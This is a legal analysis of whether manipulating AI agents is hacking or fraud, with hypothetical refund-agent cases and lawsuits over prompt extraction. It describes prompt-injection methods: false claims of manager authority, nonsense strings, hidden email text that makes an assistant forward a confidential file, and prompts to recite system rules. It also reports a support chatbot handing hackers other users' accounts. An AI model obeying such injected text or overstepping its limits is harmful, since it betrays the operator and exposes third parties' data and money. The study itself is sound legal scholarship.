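A database follows a fixed syntax that determines whether a piece of text is a command. The same command run on the same records normally gives the same result. After an attack, an investigator can point to the characters that turned the visitor's data into a command.

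Under *Van Buren*, the gate to a computer system is either up or down, and a language model is difficult to describe in those terms. It may refuse a customer's request four times and grant it the fifth time, even if the wording is identical, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random and because the earlier messages are still in the text the model is responding to. Either the gate was down four times and then up, though the customer did nothing to it, or it was never down.

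A prosecutor could answer that guessing a password works the same way. The computer refuses the wrong guesses and accepts the right one, and Morris's program got into some machines this way. Repeated failure before success is clearly not a defense there. But a correct password is a credential that belongs to someone else, and whoever guesses it is impersonating that person. The hard bargainer's fifth request contains no credential. The customer who claims to be the manager is closer to the password guesser because he gives a false identity, although the model has no way to check it.

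The two attacks also differ in what the operator invited. An operator who puts a surname field on a form invites visitors to enter their surnames, so someone who enters a database command is using the field in a way the operator never offered. An operator who sets up a chat with a refund agent invites customers to ask for refunds in their own words. A request for $900 is the same sort of message as a request for $150, sent through the same chat. The nonsense string is much more like the database command, because it has no meaning as a request and works through a quirk in how the model processes text.

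David C's warning that prompt injection is not SQL injection was about engineering, but it also matters legally. Database owners can fix SQL injection completely, so an attacker exploits a mistake. Language model operators may never have a complete fix for prompt injection. This could mean that they need more legal protection because they cannot protect themselves, or that a shop which gives a persuadable machine control of its money has accepted the risk that someone will persuade it. The comparison with SQL injection doesn't show which conclusion is right, so it supports Kilovaty for some of the five cases but not for prompt injection in general.

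### The $200 limit, in software and in prose

The five test cases assume that the refund limit appears only in the system prompt. The shop could have put it elsewhere.

| Where the shop puts the limit | What happens when the agent orders $900 | Is anything closed to the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| In the system prompt only | The money goes out | Doubtful |
| In a second model that screens orders | The screen stops most such orders | Arguable |
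| In the payment software, with an override the agent can use | The money goes out if the agent uses the override | Probably |
| In the payment software, with no override | The software refuses | Yes |

When the limit is only in the system prompt, the agent has full access to the payment software and an instruction about how to use it. Van Buren similarly had a valid login and a policy that told him what to use it for, and the Supreme Court held that he did not exceed his authorized access by breaking the policy. If an instruction does not restrict the access of the person who receives it, it is hard to see how it restricts the access of a customer who has never read it.

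The shop could reply that the department's policy was addressed to Van Buren, who was entitled to be in the database, whereas the customer was never entitled to order payments and could get one only through the agent. On this view, the payment software was always closed to him, and the $200 line merely describes how much the agent may pay him. The reply has some force, but it would also apply to every customer with a lost parcel, who gets his money through the agent too, and nobody would say that he has entered the payment software without permission. To distinguish the $900 refund from the $150 one, the shop has to rely on the instruction again.

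Subsection (a)(4) also requires that a person knowingly go beyond his authorization, and customers normally cannot see a system prompt. A customer does know about a limit if the agent has refused him three times and explained it. The shop could inform every customer by publishing the limit in the terms of use for its chat. But it would then be relying on those terms, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Power Ventures* that violating a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

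The question is easier when the payment software itself rejects any refund over $200. If the customer persuades the agent to order a $900 refund, the software blocks it and he gets nothing. To get the money, he would have to exploit a flaw in the software or steal a manager's login, and either would be hacking under any of the tests. If he instead persuades the agent to send him five refunds of $180, each is within the limit, so he has not bypassed it, though he may well have committed some other wrong.

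The most interesting version involves an override. Many companies let a clerk exceed a limit by entering a manager's approval, and a shop might let its agent do the same once a manager has agreed. A customer who poses as the manager then gets the agent to use an approval that he could not have used himself. The software contains a real barrier that distinguishes between people, and the customer is not allowed past it. This is much closer to the unauthorized use of a credential than the original case is, even though he types the same words.

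A second model that screens the agent's orders falls in between. Ordinary software blocks the order, which makes the screen look like a gate, but the decision to block depends on another model's judgment. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that operators who use one model to guard another must also protect the guard from prompt injection. He expects defenses to remain piecemeal and recommends using conventional access controls, where possible, to limit what a model can do.

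If courts count only software limits as gates, the CFAA will mainly protect shops that rarely need it, such as those with a hard cap that talk alone can't get past. The practical advantage of this rule is that a customer can tell when he has hit a software limit, because nothing he says gets past it, whereas he can't tell whether a model's refusal is a legal boundary or the opening position in a negotiation.

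### *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*

In 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued several competitors for asking its chatbot questions. The chatbot answers clinical questions. Healthcare workers can use it without limit, and the public has limited access. When American healthcare workers register, the company asks for their National Provider Identifier, a government-issued number. It regards its system prompt as one of its most valuable assets.

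OpenEvidence first sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks and had impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get full access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat by its chief medical officer, a Canadian physician who registered under his own name. Registration asked for an identifier that Canadian doctors don't have, so he entered an invalid one. Pathway argued that he passed no barrier, because he could have typed the same questions without an account. It also said he obtained nothing, because the chatbot answered each question with some version of the statement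 that it was outside its scope. For the first argument, Pathway relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the public parts of a website have no limits on access to violate.

Pathway also cited a 2024 report by the US Copyright Office, which considered whether manipulating a model with prompts counts as circumventing a technical protection under copyright law. According to Pathway, the Office concluded that it does not, because such prompts are technically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. This is one party's account, and it concerns a different statute, but the reasoning would be a problem for Kilovaty's argument because it implies that there is no technical step at which the user gets past a barrier.

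No judge ruled on these arguments in that case. Doximity, which runs a professional network for American doctors, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped the suit in October 2025 to pursue the allegations in a case it had already brought against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

The complaint against Doximity, filed in June 2025, alleged a more organized effort. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's summary in *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, it alleged that senior executives posed as physicians to gain access and systematically repeated queries to build up a set of questions and answers. Bush and Gray list some of the prompts, including a question about which AI model the service used and separate instructions to repeat its rules word for word and to write down a "secret code". None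 of these involved technical skill, and a curious doctor might ask the first.

Doximity replied that the information was no trade secret, quoting OpenEvidence's own complaint, which said that "any member of the public could easily" get the same information by asking. That admission does just as much damage to a claim of unauthorized access. If the system gives something to anyone who asks, it is hard to argue that the person who asked got past a barrier.

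OpenEvidence amended its complaint on October 29, 2025. It dropped the trade-secret claim and relied on the CFAA, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and a tort that protects personal property from interference. The court dismissed the property claim on January 22, 2026, and allowed the other three to continue, according to a quarterly report by Doximity (2026).

The CFAA claim survived, but the ruling gives little support to the view that a model's instructions are a barrier. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. OpenEvidence alleged both that the defendants posed as doctors to get accounts and that they then used manipulative prompts. A registration check that distinguishes doctors from everyone else is a much more conventional barrier than an instruction to keep the system prompt secret, and the claim could have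 survived on the false credentials alone.

The parties paused the case for mediation on June 30, 2026, and had settled by October 20 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). A third suit, against Veracity Health, settled in autumn 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The three cases therefore produced no decision on whether a person who prompts a chatbot to act against its instructions has exceeded authorized access.

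### Laws that require a security measure

Some European laws explicitly require a barrier, a requirement American courts have to infer from the word "authorization". Under Directive 2013/40, a European Union law on attacks against information systems, member states must make it a crime to access a system intentionally and without right "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. They may also punish access that infringes no security measure. The directive does not define a security measure, and it was not written with instructions to a language model in mind.

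Section 202a of the German Criminal Code is stricter than the directive requires. It punishes anyone who, without authorization, gains access to data not intended for them by overcoming special protection against such access. The maximum sentence is three years. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that copying data from the magnetic strips of bank cards was not this offense. Nothing on the strips prevented an ordinary card reader from reading them, so there was no protection to overcome.

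Weak protection can be enough under section 202a. In 2024 a court in the German town of Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under that section for using a password to open a database of a software company's customer details. The company had left the password readable in a program it distributed to its clients. The same court had at first refused to try him because it considered such an exposed password no real protection, but a higher court disagreed. The legislature did, however, intend the section to exclude protections that anyone can get past without effort.

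None of the refund customers would commit this offense, because they obtain money and section 202a protects data. It could apply to someone who extracts a system prompt. In his defense, he would compare the chatbot to the magnetic strip, which anyone with ordinary equipment can read. That comparison is convincing if one simple question is enough to get the prompt. It is less convincing if the developer has trained the model not to reveal the prompt and the user needs hours to get around the training, since the effort suggests that there was a barrier to overcome. To convict him, a German court would still have to accept that training a model to refuse is a form of access protection.

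In the hidden email case, the confidential file is data, and the mailbox has a password. But the assistant had logged in before the outsider's message arrived, so the outsider never had to get past the password himself. A prosecutor would argue that he overcame it by using a program that was already logged in. The defense would answer that he left the password untouched and overcame only the assistant's disposition to follow its instructions. The prosecutor would have an easier case if the office filtered its incoming mail for hidden commands and the outsider had disguised his text to get past the filter.

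## Is permission obtained by a trick still permission?

A manipulated agent usually agrees to what the manipulator wants and then uses access it really has. The shop gave its refund agent access to the payment software, and the office worker gave her assistant access to her mailbox. The manipulator can therefore argue that he had permission because the agent agreed. If that agreement counts as authorization, he has not hacked anything, even if he lied to get it.

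The same problem arose much earlier in trespass law, where courts have often had to decide whether a visitor who lied at the door had permission to come in. Kerr's earlier article, *Cybercrime's Scope*, compares trespass law with computer crime law. Trespass statutes forbid people to enter property without license or privilege, and computer crime statutes forbid them to access a computer without authorization.

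### Meter readers and restaurant critics

Lawyers traditionally distinguish two kinds of deceit. Fraud in the factum is a lie about what someone is agreeing to, such as telling a woman that the deed she is signing is a receipt. Her consent is void because she never agreed to transfer anything. Fraud in the inducement is a lie about a reason for agreeing, such as a buyer pretending to be a student to get a discount. The buyer has cheated the seller, but she did agree to sell at that price, so her consent usually stands unless she takes steps to undo the deal.

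In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), the Ninth Circuit applied this kind of reasoning to computer law. Farey-Jones was in a commercial lawsuit with a company and wanted its email. His lawyer sent the company's internet provider, NetGate, a subpoena (a formal demand for evidence) for every email that anyone at the company had sent or received. NetGate, which apparently had no lawyer, posted a sample of 339 messages on a website, where Farey-Jones and his lawyer read them. Most had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and many were personal or legally privileged. A magistrate judge called the subpoena "patently unlawful" and ordered the pair to pay more than $9,000.

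Employees of the company then sued under the CFAA and the Stored Communications Act, which protects email held by a provider. Judge Maxine Chesney, who ruled against Perplexity two decades later, dismissed the Stored Communications Act claims because NetGate had authorized the access. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that permission to access stored messages is valid only if the same permission would defeat a claim for trespass.

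In the court's view, a lie voids consent only if it causes a mistake about the essential character of the act, rather than about a side matter that merely helped persuade the person to consent. A busybody who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is therefore a trespasser, but a restaurant critic who poses as an ordinary customer is not, even if the restaurant would have turned him away had it known who he was.

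The judges conceded that these are "fine and sometimes incoherent distinctions". The meter reader and the critic both lie about who they are and why they have come, and both owners know they are letting in a stranger. The court separated the two cases by asking whether the intrusion harms the specific interests that trespass law protects. A householder wants to keep strangers out of her home and makes an exception for someone reading the meter, whereas a restaurant wants strangers to come in, and the critic sits where other customers sit.

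NetGate's mistake is hard to classify under the traditional scheme. NetGate knew which messages it was handing over and who wanted them, so its only mistake seems to have been about its reason for agreeing. But the court held that the mistake was essential, because the false subpoena had turned an official inspection into "private snooping". A false claim of legal power can therefore void consent even when the victim knows what he is giving up.

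The ruling is less solid as authority on the CFAA. The court disposed of the consent defense under that statute in one sentence that referred back to its earlier discussion, and it was deciding only whether the employees could go on with their case. The court said plainly that some deceit leaves consent intact, and a footnote it amended in 2004 required that the defendant consciously obtain the consent by improper means. A column in The Register therefore overstated the decision when it complained that the ruling made anyone who got access by trickery a criminal, and that nobody could now get through a day online without committing a felony. But the column was right that people will find it hard to tell in advance which lies count.

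A defendant might argue that *Van Buren*, decided 17 years later, displaced this reasoning. If the only question is whether a gate was up or down, a gatekeeper who opens it because of a lie has still opened it. But Van Buren had a genuine login that he had not obtained by deceit, so the Supreme Court did not need to consider tricked gatekeepers. A stolen password also opens the gate, and the *Theofel* court thought it obvious that a hacker who used one could not claim that the mail server had "authorized" him.

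### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program that uses its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a directory where it recorded statistics, and the company kept its billing records there too. One user named the billing file as the place for his notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

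The operating system had confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to that file. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, with no way to keep them apart. He proposed replacing file names with what he called capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so a user without that permission would have no capability to give the compiler.

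An email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has the worker's authority over her mailbox and processes text from strangers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, predicts that AI agents will multiply such deputies at superhuman rates.

Hardy's story is another answer to Khanna's argument about valid credentials. A deputy's permission does not automatically belong to whoever gives it a task. The compiler had valid permission too, but the user still had no right to overwrite the billing file.

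The story doesn't show that the user committed a crime. Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and answers as an engineer, finding that the code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. He does not report the intent of the user, who may have typed the name out of curiosity. A prosecutor could argue that the user used the compiler's permission to do something he wasn't allowed to do himself, and the defense could argue that the company had built a program that let anyone do so.

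The user did not lie either. He gave the compiler a real file name, and the compiler did what he asked. The hard bargainer does something similar when he uses only true statements to get a $900 refund he had no authority to order. A deputy can therefore be confused without being deceived, so the idea of a confused deputy is too broad to serve as a test for when a trick voids consent.

### Calling the help desk

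Company help desk workers have long been deputies of this kind. A caller claims to be an employee who has lost his password, which the worker can reset. The worker resets it to help the account's owner, but gives a stranger access to the account.

In the summer of 2026, federal prosecutors in Chicago unsealed a complaint against Peter Stokes, 19, whom they accuse of belonging to a criminal group called Scattered Spider. According to the complaint, quoted in The Record's *Teen suspect in Scattered Spider hacks is extradited to US*, callers posing as employees of a jewelry retailer asked its help desk in May 2025 to reset their passwords and the phones that received their login codes. Within two or three hours they controlled three accounts, two of them belonging to IT administrators. They then allegedly stole data and demanded $8 million, which the retailer did not pay.

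Prosecutors charged Stokes with both cyber intrusion and fraud, as well as conspiracy, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*. Thalha Jubair, another alleged member, also faces both kinds of charge: two counts of computer fraud, two of wire fraud and three of conspiracy, with a maximum of 95 years in prison, according to the department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Neither man has been tried in the United States on these charges. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in Britain, Jubair and another man admitted conspiring to commit unauthorized acts against the computers of London's transport authority.

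A crime may be called hacking even when the conviction is for other offenses. In November 2026 a judge sentenced Tyler Buchanan to six years in prison. He had used deceptive text messages to help the group get into companies' systems. The US Department of Justice called his crime hacking in the title of *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026), but according to Krebs in *Scattered Spider*, he had admitted to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft.

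Albert and colleagues thought that hackers who trick employees over the phone rarely face much risk under the CFAA. That is compatible with these charges, because the callers also logged in to other people's accounts themselves once the help desk had reset the passwords. A prosecutor doesn't have to choose between fraud and hacking, since the call provides the false statement for a fraud count and the login provides the access for a hacking count.

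The worker's consent is no defense to the hacking count. She agreed to restore an employee's access to his own account, so her mistake about who was calling was also a mistake about what she was doing. The caller is much more like the false meter reader than like the critic.

### When the help desk is an agent

In 2026 hackers used the same trick on an AI system instead of a worker. They asked Meta's support chatbot, which could help people who had trouble with their Instagram accounts, for access to other people's accounts, and it complied (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). The abuse went on for months and affected accounts without two-factor authentication (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). Hackers stole over 20,000 accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*).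 Meta fixed the flaw and sent out data-breach notices.

A hacker who logs in to a stranger's Instagram account knows he doesn't have the stranger's permission. It makes little legal difference to the login whether he got the password from a clerk, a chatbot or a note stuck to a monitor.

Cases in which the agent does everything itself are harder. When a refund agent pays or an email assistant forwards a file, the manipulator never logs in to anything he shouldn't. *Theofel* is a better guide here than the help-desk prosecutions, because NetGate retrieved the emails for Farey-Jones, who did not break into its servers. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit held that causing NetGate to retrieve them was itself "access" under the Stored Communications Act. The same court read "access" narrowly in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, but that case involved a different statute and users who had got what they asked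 for.

NetGate, however, was run by people, who could be mistaken about a subpoena. Whether software can hold a false belief is disputed. The manipulator might argue that if the agent wasn't mistaken, its consent was sound. That would be true only if the agent's consent counted as the shop's, and agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, gives reasons to doubt that it did.

Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that a human agent has actual authority to do what the principal, the person he works for, has told him to do, and what he reasonably believes those instructions imply. Suppose a manager tells her assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant may choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, since she left the method to him. By this standard, a human refund clerk with an explicit limit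 of $200 would have authority to pay $150 for a lost parcel, even if the customer was lying about the loss, but he would have no authority to pay $900. An impostor claiming to be the manager could not give him that authority, because it has to come from the employer.

A firm must honor a deal that its clerk had no authority to make if the firm's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that he had it. This rule, called apparent authority, protects only people who don't know that the authority is missing. The hard bargainer might rely on it until the agent tells him about the limit on its authority. The customer who poses as the manager can't, because posing suggests he knew the agent would not pay a customer who asked in his own name.

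Strictly, none of this applies to an AI agent. Legal agency begins when two parties agree that one will act for the other, and Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot agree to anything. They call AI agents tools, as the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant. On this view, the refund agent has technical permissions but no legal authority, and its approval is at most evidence of what the shop has allowed.

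The shop can't simply disown that evidence. Desai and Riedl recount a dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. But that customer had not lied, and a rule that protects honest people who rely on a firm's software does not help someone who knows that the firm never agreed.

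### What a computer owner agrees to in advance

If only the operator can give permission, a court has to work out what the operator agreed to by setting up a machine that responds to strangers. England's High Court considered a simpler version of this question in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon was 16 when an insurance company dismissed him after three months. He downloaded a program that kept emailing the company until someone stopped it. The company's servers received about half a million messages, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager.

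Prosecutors charged him under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which then covered unauthorized modification of a computer's contents. Under section 17, a modification was unauthorized if the person who caused it was not entitled to decide whether it should be made and did not have consent from anyone who was. Parliament has since reworded the definition but kept both conditions, and the section has a similar test for access to programs and data.

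Lennon was not entitled to decide what went onto the company's servers. His lawyer argued that Lennon had the company's consent, because it had set up the servers to receive email and so had agreed to each message. The first judge accepted this and dismissed the case, but the High Court disagreed. Mr Justice Jack compared the company to a householder, who lets members of the public walk up the path to his door but does not consent to burglars, or to having his letter box choked with rubbish. The company's implied consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt its system rather than to communicate with the company. The case went back to the lower court, and Lennon pleaded guilty, according to Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

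The judge suggested testing whether Lennon knew he lacked consent by considering what answer he would have expected if he had asked the company. It would have let him send one email about his dismissal, but not half a million.

The *Lennon* test is attractive for AI agents because it depends on how the owner would have responded, rather than on how the machine did. But it conflicts with *Theofel* if a court applies it to every lie. The restaurant would have said no to the critic, yet he is still not a trespasser. A shop would also say no to a customer who asked for $150 for a parcel he had received, and the *Lennon* test alone would make that customer a hacker as well as a cheat.

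The judges did not go that far and declined to define the full limits of implied consent. Lord Justice Keene distinguished email that a recipient merely doesn't want from email that overwhelms the server. Mr Justice Jack thought the false sender's name also made Lennon's emails unauthorized, since the company had not agreed to receive malicious messages in its manager's name. But he added that a false name might be harmless in other circumstances, such as a joke. Asking what the owner would have said therefore seems more useful when the sender is using the system against its owner than when he is telling an ordinary lie through it.

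### The false manager and the hidden email

The customer who poses as the shop's manager has a weaker claim to consent than the customer with the parcel, who only gives the shop a false reason to pay. The supposed manager falsely claims the power to order payments, much as Farey-Jones's subpoena purported to have a legal power it lacked, and the court in *Theofel* treated that as an essential mistake. Under the English Act, nobody entitled to approve a $900 refund had approved one, and he presumably knew it.

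That defeats his defense but doesn't quite prove that he hacked. The decision in *Theofel* depended on the interest the statute protected, the privacy of stored email, whereas this customer wanted money. The shop lets anyone talk to its agent, so his permission to use the chat is probably still valid despite the lie, as the critic's permission to sit down is. A prosecutor would still have to show that the payment software was closed to him, which is doubtful when the limit is only in the prompt. If he had instead used the manager's name to get other customers' addresses, his case would be much more like NetGate's.

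The outsider who sends the hidden email has a weaker claim to permission. The worker let her assistant handle her mail, but she gave the outsider no permission, and he never asked her for any. He can point only to the assistant's compliance and to the general permission to send people email. In complying, the assistant made the same mistake as the compiler, because it used the worker's authority for someone who had none. *Lennon* weighs against relying on the general permission to send email, since invisible text is not meant to tell the worker anything, and she would obviously have refused if he had asked her to send him the file.

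His best reply is that she accepted the risk by letting software act on messages from strangers. But a householder who leaves a gullible teenager in charge has not invited the false meter reader in. The worker may have been careless, and her employer may have a complaint about that, but she did not consent by being careless. In *Theofel*, the Ninth Circuit also held that people with data on someone else's computer can sue under the CFAA if they suffer loss, so she or a client named in the file might have a claim even if an outside company owns the mail server.

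## Can a machine be deceived?

NetGate handed over the emails because the people who ran it mistook an invalid subpoena for a valid one. When an AI agent approves a refund based on a false claim, no person has made such a mistake. This is a bigger problem for a fraud charge than for a hacking charge, because fraud has traditionally required a person to believe something false.

In 1903 an English judge, Mr Justice Buckley, defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe that something false is true. Later courts required proof of that belief. In *Regina v Laverty* (1970), a man had sold a car with false number plates. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the buyer had cared only about whether the seller owned the car. Lord Parker said that the prosecution must always prove what effect the lie had on the victim's mind.

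*Davies v Flackett* (1973) is the usual English authority for the rule that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind. According to a published summary of the case, the rule may not apply under the Theft Acts, which then contained the main English fraud offences. However, it became the accepted view there too.

### The gap in English law

The Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002), a report by the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains how the victim's mind became important. The older offence used the phrase "false pretence", which focuses on what the offender did. The Theft Act 1968 replaced it with "deception" because the reformers wanted courts to look at the effect on the person deceived. They did not expect the new wording to change the outcome of many cases.

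Under the new wording, a person who lied to a machine committed no deception offence. He was normally guilty of theft if he got goods from it, but he might have committed no offence if he got a service, such as internet access paid for with someone else's card details. In May 2004 the government accepted in Parliament that the existing offence did not cover giving false details to get paid-for data from the internet (Hansard, 2004).

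A customer who lied to a refund agent would also have been hard to prosecute. In 1996 the House of Lords decided that a fraudster who receives a bank transfer does not obtain property belonging to another, because the balance in his account never belonged to anyone else. Parliament quickly created an offence of obtaining a money transfer, but that offence also required deception. If software alone had processed the customer's lie, a prosecutor would have had to try a theft charge instead.

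The belief requirement had already caused difficulty with human victims. When a customer pays with a stolen credit card, the card company still pays the shop, so the shop assistant has little reason to wonder whether he is allowed to use it. The House of Lords nevertheless held that he deceives the assistant, because she would have refused the card if she had known he was not allowed to use it. According to the Law Commission, many lawyers found this reasoning artificial. The prosecution could also fail if the assistant testified that she would have taken the card regardless.

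One solution was to extend the meaning of "deception" to cover machines. Parliament had done something similar for forgery in 1981, by providing that inducing a person to accept a false document as genuine includes inducing a machine to respond as if the document were genuine. In 2000 the Law Commission suggested the same for deception, but the responses persuaded it that this was too artificial. It also decided that the main wrong was taking something valuable without paying for it, not giving false information. It compared someone who puts a foreign coin into a vending machine with someone who opens the machine with a screwdriver. Only the first makes anything like a false statement, but it would be absurd to punish him and not the other. The Commission therefore recommended an offence of obtaining services dishonestly, closer to theft than to fraud, which would also cover people who manipulate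 a machine without giving it false information.

### How legislatures filled the gap

Parliament created that offence but went further than the Law Commission had thought necessary. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud if he dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and he knows that it is, or might be. Nobody has to believe it, and he doesn't have to succeed. Under subsection (5), a person may make a representation by submitting it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved.

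The official *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. They explain that Parliament worded the subsection broadly because it would be artificial to distinguish a lie that only software receives from a false letter that never reaches its reader. A refund agent is plainly a system designed to respond to communications.

Germany kept its ordinary fraud offence and added a separate one for data processing. Section 263 of the German Criminal Code requires the offender to cause or maintain an error. A University of Tübingen (2024) teaching note explains that only people can err, not data-processing systems, so section 263a replaces deception and error with influence on the result of data processing. The offender must damage another person's property by influencing that result, intending an unlawful financial benefit. The possible methods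 are configuring a program incorrectly, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authorization, or otherwise influencing the processing without authorization. The maximum sentence is five years, the same as for ordinary fraud. A teaching script from TU Dresden defines data as any information that someone has coded or could code, which would include a typed message. It adds that the offender need only be one cause of the result, so a manipulator couldn't use the model's random choice of tokens as a defence.

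Germany wrote its computer fraud offence for machines, but its courts have often decided what counts as unauthorized by asking whether the same conduct would deceive a person. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice held that a man who uses his own card and PIN to withdraw cash he cannot repay does not commit computer fraud. The court reasoned that he would not have deceived a clerk who checked only what the cash machine checks.

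Article 8 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (the Budapest Convention) requires member countries to have an offence of this general kind. It covers anyone who intentionally and without right causes another person to lose property by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing data, or by interfering with how a computer system functions. The person must also have a fraudulent or dishonest intent to gain. The convention's *Explanatory Report* says that these crimes mostly consist of feeding incorrect data into a computer, but that the article is meant to cover any undue manipulation. The article excludes legitimate commercial practices. It also excludes price-comparison programs, even those a shopping site has not authorized, because their users have no dishonest intent.

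Australian legislatures redefined deception, an approach that the Law Commission had rejected. In New South Wales, deception also includes causing a computer or other machine to respond in a way that the person has no authority to cause, according to the NSW Parliament's note on the bill. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 192B Crimes Act 1900* sets out the resulting section. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 134.2 Criminal Code Act 1995* gives nearly the same definition for the federal offence of obtaining a financial advantage from a government body by deception, which carries up to ten years in prison.

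### The five cases under these laws

None of these legislatures was thinking of language models, so the results below are predictions.

| Case | Fraud Act, section 2 | German section 263a | Budapest Convention, Article 8 | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonsense string | Doubtful | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
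| Hard bargain | No | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on dishonesty |
| Hidden email | Only if he wants money or property | Probably not | Only if the firm loses something of value | Only with a financial gain or loss |

The customer who lies about the parcel and the one who pretends to be the manager are easy to convict everywhere. Both give the system false information to get money, and it doesn't matter that the first customer's $150 was within the agent's limit. American lawyers have to ask whether the false manager entered a closed part of the computer. A prosecutor in London or Berlin can ignore that question and charge him with fraud or computer fraud.

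The nonsense string separates the laws more clearly, because meaningless characters don't assert anything and it is hard to find a false representation of fact or law in them. The *Fraud Act 2006* allows a representation to be implied, and a prosecutor might argue that anyone who uses a refund chat implies that their request is genuine, but that seems strained. The UK government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) concluded that the Act could cope with rapidly developing technology. That is a fair judgment about lies told to machines, but it is less convincing for manipulation that contains no lie.

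The string could fall under the last variant of the German offence, "other unauthorized influence". The defense would argue that the string is nothing like a deception, because it would only have puzzled a human clerk. The prosecution would reply that this variant exists for manipulations that have no human equivalent. Austria's offence, as set out in JUSLINE's *§ 148a StGB Betrügerischer Datenverarbeitungsmißbrauch*, avoids most of this dispute. It covers influencing the result of automated processing by entering data, and it doesn't require the data to be incorrect, so long as the offender causes a loss and intends to enrich himself unlawfully.

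A law that covers the nonsense string because it requires no falsehood may also cover the hard bargainer. Everything he tells the agent is true, so he makes no false representation under English law, and a German court would probably compare him with the man who withdrew cash he could not repay. The Budapest Convention's exception for ordinary commerce also protects him, since haggling is a very common commercial practice. His legal risk is greater in New South Wales. Nobody authorized customers to cause a $900 payment, and that is enough to meet the definition of deception there. He would have to argue that he did not act dishonestly, which is a separate requirement. The Australian definition also raises the difficulty that American courts have with hacking, because a court must decide what an outsider may cause an agent to do when the only limit is a sentence in its system prompt.

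The outsider who sends the hidden email mostly escapes these laws because they protect wealth, and he takes a file. In England, the gain or loss he intends must be in money or other property, and courts have held that confidential information is not property. If he plans to sell the file or use it to cheat the firm, he does intend such a gain, but the offence also requires a false representation. Hidden text written to look as if it came from the worker counts as one, while a bare command to forward the file arguably does not. In Germany, the firm must lose assets, and it still has its copy of the file. The Council of Europe interprets loss of property broadly enough to include intangible things with economic value, which might cover a trade secret that the leak has made worthless.

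### Three views of deceiving a model

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), a dispute about the conditions on a car park ticket, Lord Denning said that a customer could protest to the ticket machine or even swear at it, but it would "remain unmoved". English judges developed the rule that a machine cannot be deceived, because it has no mind, for machines like that one. Anthropic's shop agent, by contrast, gave away a tungsten cube because people kept asking. An agent that responds to reasons, pleas and claims of rank is at least a harder case for that rule.

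The traditional view is that a victim of deception must hold a false belief, and that only something with a mind can hold beliefs. This limits fraud to the wrong of corrupting another person's judgment so that she gives up her own money. A machine has no judgment to corrupt, and its owner can still validly complain that someone took his property. On this view, better language skills make no difference, because a model that writes "I understand that your parcel never arrived" has produced a likely sentence, which doesn't show whether it believes anything.

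But the stolen-card cases count against this view. Courts found deception in them even though the shop assistant had probably never thought about the customer's right to use the card. If a person can be deceived without actively believing anything, the lack of a belief is a weaker reason to exclude machines. Deception is also harder to prove when the alleged victim is a machine. In *Laverty*, the prosecution could have asked the buyer why he bought the car, but a model's explanation of its own action is only more generated text, which may not describe what produced the action. Philosophers also disagree about what a belief is, so it would be unfortunate if a customer's guilt depended on whether the shop's software had one.

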